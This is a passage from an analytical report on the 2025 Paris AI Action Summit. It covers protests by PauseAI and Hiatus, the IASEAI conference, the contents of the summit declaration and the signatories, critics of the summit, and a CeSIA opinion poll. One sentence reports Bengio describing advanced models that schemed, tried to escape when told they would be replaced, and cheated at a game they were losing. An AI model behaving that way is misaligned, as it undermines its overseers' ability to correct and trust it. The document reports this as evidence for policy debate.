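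PauseAI also announced protests in 18 cities between 7 and 11 February, including Paris, New York, Melbourne and three towns in Norway. The list also included Kinshasa, Brazzaville and N'Djaména, so the movement had at least some volunteers outside rich countries. Antoine de Scorraille, asking people on an effective altruism message board to join the Paris demonstration on 10 February, wrote that "we are a handful of people" and that each extra person would be "a tremendous asset". It is unclear whether the forum or the Paris demonstration went ahead as planned.

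The petition opened on 17 January 2025, 24 days before the summit, and gathered 1,141 signatures. It named Macron as the decision-maker. Its main demand was that the organisers and national delegations make AI safety "the focus of this and future AI Summits". PauseAI's detailed requests were smaller. It wanted at least one session on global treaties to limit catastrophic risks and restrain the companies racing to build more capable systems, at least one more on international bodies to enforce those treaties, and help for delegates to share good practice.

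PauseAI's headline demand was never realistic, since work on the five tracks had been under way since the previous summer. But two sessions would have fitted into a two-day summit without displacing discussion of jobs or culture, and would have presented loss of control to government delegations, which CeSIA's side events could not do. PauseAI might have done better to lead with the request for two sessions, and to make it several months earlier.

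PauseAI was partly right to complain in its petition that the programme left "insufficient space" for catastrophic risk, loss of control and wider safety issues. Loss of control was missing from the published programme. But PauseAI defined AI safety in the petition as the prevention of serious harm from AI, and by that definition the trust track's work on cyberattacks and malicious use was safety work. PauseAI was more open about its fears than CeSIA, and wrote of "the extinction of humanity" in the petition.

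The petition was more international than French. Vinje (2025), in *Thanks for supporting our petition that AI-safety should be the focus*, wrote to the signatories from Norway on 4 February and pointed them to the nearest protest. Signatures from any country counted, so the total of 1,141 is a poor measure of the pressure Macron faced from French voters, and it would be a small number even if every signatory were French.

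### Hiatus and the counter-summit

Other opposition in Paris that week had different reasons from Pause IA's. Hiatus, a coalition of French civil society organisations, launched on 7 February to resist the "massive and generalised" deployment of AI. In its founding manifesto, reproduced in part in *Pour résister à l’IA et son monde !* (jmfouquer, 2025), the coalition accused the state of subordinating public policy to the interests of the technology industry. It also objected to AI's spread through public services, workplaces and homes, and to politicians presenting this as inevitable.

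Hiatus (2025) also objected that chips and data centres use up minerals, water and energy, and that the industry depends on badly treated workers, many of them in poorer countries. The coalition saw the data and capital behind AI as the property of multinationals and a "military-industrial complex". According to Heise's *France*, a German news report, it wanted democratic control of AI and a drastic limit on its use, so that human, social and environmental rights come first.

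On the afternoon of 10 February, while leaders and executives met at the Grand Palais, a counter-summit called "For a humanism of our time" took place nearby at the Théâtre de la Concorde. Éric Sadin, a philosopher of digital technology, devised the event, and the national journalists' union (SNJ) co-organised it. Éric Barbier, a reporter at *L'Est Républicain* and the union's specialist on generative AI, was among the organisers, according to Nouvel Hay's *Un contre-sommet de l’I.A* (2025). The organisers announced about twenty speakers, including teachers, translators, dubbing actors and animators, who would describe how AI was already affecting their work.

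Nineteen organisations of writers, artists and translators backed the event in a statement by the Intersyndicale artistes-auteur·ices (2025). They opposed the "plundering" of creative works to train models, insecure employment, and a culture run for profit. These complaints were more specific than Pause IA's, because a translator can use invoices to show that rates have fallen, whereas extinction is a possible future harm.

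The critics and Pause IA shared several concerns. In its counter-report, Pause IA also discussed jobs and artists. It attacked the commission for claiming, without a source, that AI does not endanger the originality of creative work, a passage the speakers at the theatre could have used. Both groups also thought that companies with a financial stake had too much influence over French policy.

However, Pause IA wanted to stop the training of more powerful models, while Hiatus wanted to limit the use of existing ones. An employer could still have replaced a translator with current software during a pause on training, and a laboratory could still have trained a more dangerous model under limits on use, unless those limits also cut off its revenue or its data centres.

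The deeper disagreement was about what would make AI acceptable. Pause IA would let development resume once it was safe. In its manifesto, Hiatus rejected the idea that AI will necessarily bring progress as long as people take "certain risks" into account. It also doubted that AI has the revolutionary powers its promoters claim, whereas Pause IA's whole case rests on AI becoming extraordinarily powerful. Someone who thinks the industry exaggerates may well see a warning about superhuman AI as more advertising. This is the division between ethics and safety that CeSIA's founders had worried about making worse.

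Pause IA is not known to have acted jointly with Hiatus or the organisers of the counter-summit. It did not sign the artists' statement, but this is unsurprising because the statement came from professional bodies. Some critics were even further from Pause IA's position. AGAIP (2025), a Paris student group that calls itself anti-industrial, reported that its members blocked a building of the EHESS, a graduate school of social sciences, on the morning of 7 February. They wanted to stop classes that "celebrated" technological development and to debate the dangers of AI with the students there.

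## The IASEAI conference and the dispute over the final declaration

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) held its first conference at the OECD's headquarters in Paris on 6 and 7 February 2025, while Pause IA was recruiting for its demonstrations. Several of the scientists best known for warning about AI attended. Stuart Russell, who had spoken at the Paris symposium in October, co-founded the association and is its president. IASEAI is an international non-profit rather than a French group, although its headquarters are in Paris.

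Attendance was free but by invitation. According to the Civic Tech Field Guide's *Conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*, people applied with a statement of interest or a proposal for a talk or poster. The American Center for AI Policy, in *IASEAI '25* (2025), wrote that the conference mainly brought together people "already committed to AI safety". Forrester, in *Lessons From The Inaugural Conference Of The International Association*, regretted that ordinary businesses, the AI companies' customers, were "conspicuously absent". Agreement among the speakers is therefore weak evidence of opinion in the wider field.

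No speaker from CeSIA, Pause IA or SaferAI appears in accounts of the conference, though their members may have been in the audience. The closest link to the French process was Nicolas Moës, who joined a panel on the second day. He headed The Future Society, which had run the expert consultation for the summit.

Russell opened by warning that humanity could have a future with safe and ethical AI or a future with no AI, but was pursuing a third option. He compared this to the whole human race boarding an aeroplane that must stay in the air forever, with no safety standards. The comparison fits a system that people can no longer switch off, but it fits most present uses of AI less well, because a company can withdraw a bad hiring algorithm.

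Geoffrey Hinton gave his talk, "What Is Understanding?", remotely. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *The path to safe, ethical AI*, he was answering critics who call language models mere autocomplete. Hinton argued that the models work out meaning from context rather than storing sentences, and that they treat words like "flexible Lego blocks" that adapt to the words around them. He said human memory also reconstructs events rather than replaying them. He expected AI to surpass people, a "very scary conclusion", because AI systems can share trillions of bits at once while people pass on knowledge in small pieces.

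The second half of this argument doesn't depend on the first, since a system that pools what many copies have learned could outperform people whether or not it understands as they do. But neither half shows that people would lose control of it. Yoshua Bengio addressed loss of control more directly. According to Lusinchi (2025), in *AI's Fast-Forward Button*, he described advanced models that schemed, tried to escape when told they would be replaced, and cheated in a game they were about to lose. A model that misbehaves in a test may not do so in ordinary use, but this was the kind of evidence that Bouverot had told an interviewer did not exist.

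Joseph Stiglitz, a Nobel laureate in economics, was more worried about companies than about AI itself. SCTY's *AI at a Crossroads* (2025), an attendee's blog post, quotes him as saying that firms whose interests differ from society's are unlikely to build AI that serves society. He thought regulation could help but would "always be imperfect". The computer scientist Alistair Knott reports in *What happened at the Paris AI Summit* that Stiglitz also expected rapid progress to leave one company dominant and to increase inequality, especially between countries.

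The journalist Maria Ressa argued that democracies had begun to elect autocratic leaders because the online information system "rewards lying". She blamed recommendation algorithms in particular and told the AI specialists in the room that they were responsible. A similar complaint had led Lê Nguyên Hoang to co-found Tournesol.

Speakers from the AI ethics and AI safety camps, whose quarrel CeSIA's founders had feared, appeared on the same programme at the OECD and sometimes agreed. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, said that nobody should develop fully autonomous AI agents. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, wanted companies to build "tool AI" for particular purposes and submit it for inspection before release, as drug companies do. He thought the United States and China should each restrict artificial general intelligence (AGI), first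 at home and then by agreement. He argued that this was in their own interest because neither could control AGI, which would persuade only governments that already believed they couldn't.

### The call to action and its timing

IASEAI ended the conference with a ten-point call to action for lawmakers, academics and the public. It asked them to recognise how significant recent AI developments were, prevent AI from disrupting institutions and society, and put more public money into research. It also wanted binding safety standards and global cooperation.

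The call came too late to affect the summit's closing text. According to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025), all member states' delegations had voted to endorse the declaration by 7.09 pm on 6 February, the first evening of the conference. IASEAI issued its call the next day. The AI policy publication Transformer had leaked a draft the week before, and its article *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* reports that the final text was identical to that draft. At the summit, leaders were therefore deciding whether to sign the declaration rather than what it should say.

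### The Bletchley and Paris declarations compared

The Paris declaration's formal title is "Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet". It differs from the Bletchley declaration most on the subjects that the safety groups cared about.

| Subject | Bletchley, November 2023 | Paris, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Severe risks | A warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, through misuse or problems of control | Nothing on catastrophic harm, weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control; a promise to keep addressing risks to "information integrity" |
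| Testing | A strong responsibility on developers of the most powerful models to test them for safety; plans for better evaluation tools and public expertise | Nothing on testing advanced models; "audit" occurs once, in a list of work that a public interest AI initiative will support |
| Company commitments | Encouragement to developers to be open about how they measure and reduce dangerous capabilities | One clause noting the voluntary commitments from the earlier summits; no new request |
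| Follow-up | Support for an international research network on the safety of advanced AI, and another meeting in 2024 | Four forthcoming events, plus a UN dialogue on AI governance and a UN scientific panel |

The Paris declaration uses the phrase "AI safety" only where the signatories praise the Bletchley and Seoul summits. They "commend" the role of those summits but "note" the companies' commitments, which in diplomatic language means acknowledging them without endorsing them. Transformer therefore exaggerated when it wrote that Paris had ignored the Seoul promises "entirely", though the declaration does not state what the companies had promised or whether they had done it.

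Knott points out that the signatories also left the International AI Safety Report out of the declaration. Governments had commissioned the report at Bletchley to inform the Paris discussions, and Bengio and 95 other experts had published it on 29 January. According to Transformer, the organisers relegated it to a side event. Leaving the report out of the declaration is harder to defend than leaving out a sentence about extinction, because governments could have welcomed the report as science without accepting any particular forecast.

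The wider agenda did not require these cuts, since the Bletchley Declaration had covered bias, privacy and the digital divide as well as catastrophic harm.

The Paris declaration is more specific about other matters, including several modest projects whose existence can be checked. Nine countries, among them Kenya, Chile, Germany and India, founded the platform for public interest AI. The signatories welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use at the International Energy Agency. According to Climate Action, the agency's head announced at the summit that the observatory would open on 10 April. The signatories also backed a network of observatories on jobs.

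### Who signed, and why two governments refused

The declaration officially has 60 signatories, including 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. The list in the French presidency press office's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive pour la population* (2025) matches the one the Prime Minister of Canada published online in English.

Published counts of the signatories differ, partly because the presidency issued two lists with the same date. The Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) has 73 numbered entries, but Estonia appears twice, Cambodia is missing, and the total includes organisations such as UNESCO, Sciences Po and Hugging Face. CSIS counted 61 countries and regional blocs, and Climate Action counted 63 signatories.

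Reuters reported that day that the United States had given no immediate reason for refusing to sign. According to CSIS, American officials reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. The declaration uses "diversity" twice, about the AI ecosystem and languages, so officials may have objected more to the word than to any policy. Vice President JD Vance made a broader argument in his summit speech, warning that excessive regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off". Including the Bletchley warnings would probably have made the declaration even less acceptable to the United States.

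Britain's stated reasons sound closer to those of the safety groups. A government spokesperson said the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". In a footnote, the signatories limited the declaration to civil uses of AI and said the earlier summits had done the same, so Britain can hardly have expected it to cover military AI. But the British complaint was fair with regard to civilian models, which a terrorist could misuse to help make a weapon.

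Britain, like France, was retreating from "safety", so this evidence does not make it a defender of the Bletchley agenda. Prime Minister Keir Starmer stayed away from Paris, and his recent plan for AI put innovation first and scarcely mentioned safety, according to eWeek's *4 Crucial Takeaways from the Paris AI Summit*. His spokesperson told reporters that Britain would only sign what was in its national interest. Alex Norris, a British minister, denied that the government was siding with Washington. Days later, Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute.

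### The critics

In a newsletter article from the spring of 2026, CeSIA recalled Macron's promise that France and Europe would "accelerate", and wrote that governments had made no significant progress at the summit on coordinating their response to AI's risks. The declaration supports that judgement. No response to the final text from Pause IA or SaferAI is known, but the summit fell short of PauseAI's petition, since the signatories mentioned neither a treaty to limit catastrophic risk nor a body to enforce one.

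The international critics responded faster and more angrily. Russell, reacting to the leaked draft, called its omission of catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". The Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign. Its president, Tegmark, said the declaration ignored the consensus at Bletchley on risks from "smarter-than-human" systems. He was right that the warning had been dropped, but he overstated the earlier agreement. Governments at Bletchley had written about models that match or exceed the most capable ones of the day, which is a lower threshold than exceeding human intelligence.

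Bengio spent the summit week explaining the risks of the most advanced models at a series of side events. Knott attended a workshop on AI safety institutes, where speakers called the summit "a wasted opportunity". They had wanted to hear more about the International AI Safety Report and to have companies present their safety procedures for outsiders to criticise. The American and French institutes contributed to the workshop, but Knott doesn't say which speakers made these complaints, so they may not have come from the institutes.

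Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity" and asked for "greater focus and urgency". He thought AI could reach human level by 2027 and almost certainly would by 2030. Amodei runs one of the companies in the race he was warning about, so he has an interest in persuading people that the technology is powerful, but he also had a good deal to lose from the stricter rules that such a forecast would justify. His criticism also applies to his own industry, since no company presented its safety framework in Paris.

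### The case for the wider agenda

The organisers' best reply is that work on safety had moved elsewhere rather than stopped, including to INESIA and the G7's Hiroshima process, which had produced a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. On 7 February, officials were due to launch a framework for reporting on that code in the same OECD complex where IASEAI was meeting. The OECD listed Clara Chappaz, the French minister for AI, among those attending. If companies report regularly to a permanent organisation, it matters less whether a summit declaration mentions their commitments. But the code is voluntary, and a company's report on itself is a weaker check than an outside test.

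The summit's working group on governance also considered safety. Its co-chairs, Abhishek Singh of India's electronics and IT ministry and Henri Verdier of the French foreign ministry, described seven months of meetings between 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups. Their *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* defended a "broad lens" that included technical standards, ethics guidelines and safety frameworks. They wanted a map of what AI governance needed and where everyone could agree.

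The declaration's broad scope also attracted more countries. Of the 58 that signed in Paris, 36 had not signed at Bletchley, including Senegal, Cambodia, Uruguay and Kazakhstan. These countries may have had little reason to endorse a warning about models that none of them was building.

The other 22, including China, India, France, Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria, had endorsed the warning 15 months earlier, so it was acceptable well beyond the rich countries. Repeating it in Paris would have meant asking the newcomers to accept it too. They might have refused, but there is no sign that the organisers asked them, and Bouverot's own doubts about loss of control are a simpler explanation for the omission.

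It is therefore fair to say that some parts of AI safety were "absorbed". Cybersecurity and malicious use were on the summit's programme, the declaration mentioned manipulation of information, and company reporting went to the OECD. Loss of control was absent from the summit's official results and came up only at the side events.

Some European officials told CSIS that, given the lack of tangible results, they were considering asking for an end to the summits so that governments could concentrate on the UN and other existing bodies. That would fit the Paris declaration, in which the signatories promised to avoid duplication and did not mention a next summit in the series, even though India, the co-chair, expected to host one. Ending the summits would have deprived the safety groups of the only regular meeting that had begun with their subject.

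### The poll on accelerating AI

Both sides claimed to serve the public, and the OpinionWay poll for CeSIA gives some idea of what the French wanted. CeSIA published the results in spring 2026, shortly before a G7 ministerial meeting in Paris on 29 May. In the poll, 8% of respondents wanted to accelerate AI in France and Europe, and 42% wanted to slow or pause it. CeSIA doesn't explain in its article what the other half preferred.

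Respondents also preferred, by 62% to 21%, that AI be "oriented above all towards safety, rights and ethics" rather than "performance and innovation". Nearly eight in ten supported international agreements to ban uses and capabilities of AI that threaten human life or fundamental rights. Seventy-eight percent worried that AI could help someone design chemical or biological weapons, and 75% feared losing control of some AI systems.

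These figures count against Macron's promise to accelerate, but they support the declaration's critics less clearly. Someone who cares about deepfakes and discrimination would choose "safety, rights and ethics" just as readily as someone who fears extinction, and the Paris signatories had also called for AI that was ethical, safe and based on human rights. The 75% figure bears more directly on the dispute, since the declaration left out loss of control. But people can worry about many things at once, and CeSIA reports no question that required respondents to rank loss of control against jobs, energy or falling behind the United States.

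CeSIA paid for the poll while campaigning for international red lines, one of the measures the poll tested. The choice and wording of questions can greatly affect answers, though CeSIA's role is no reason to think OpinionWay's figures are wrong. CeSIA's article gives no sample size, fieldwork dates or full questionnaire, so readers can't calculate a margin of error or see what respondents read before answering.

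The poll also cannot establish what the French thought in February 2025. CeSIA published it about 15 months after the summit, when models were far more capable and Anthropic had withheld one from the public because of its cyberattack capabilities. Without a poll with the same questions from early 2025, it is unclear whether opinion hardened in the meantime or the same majorities existed all along.
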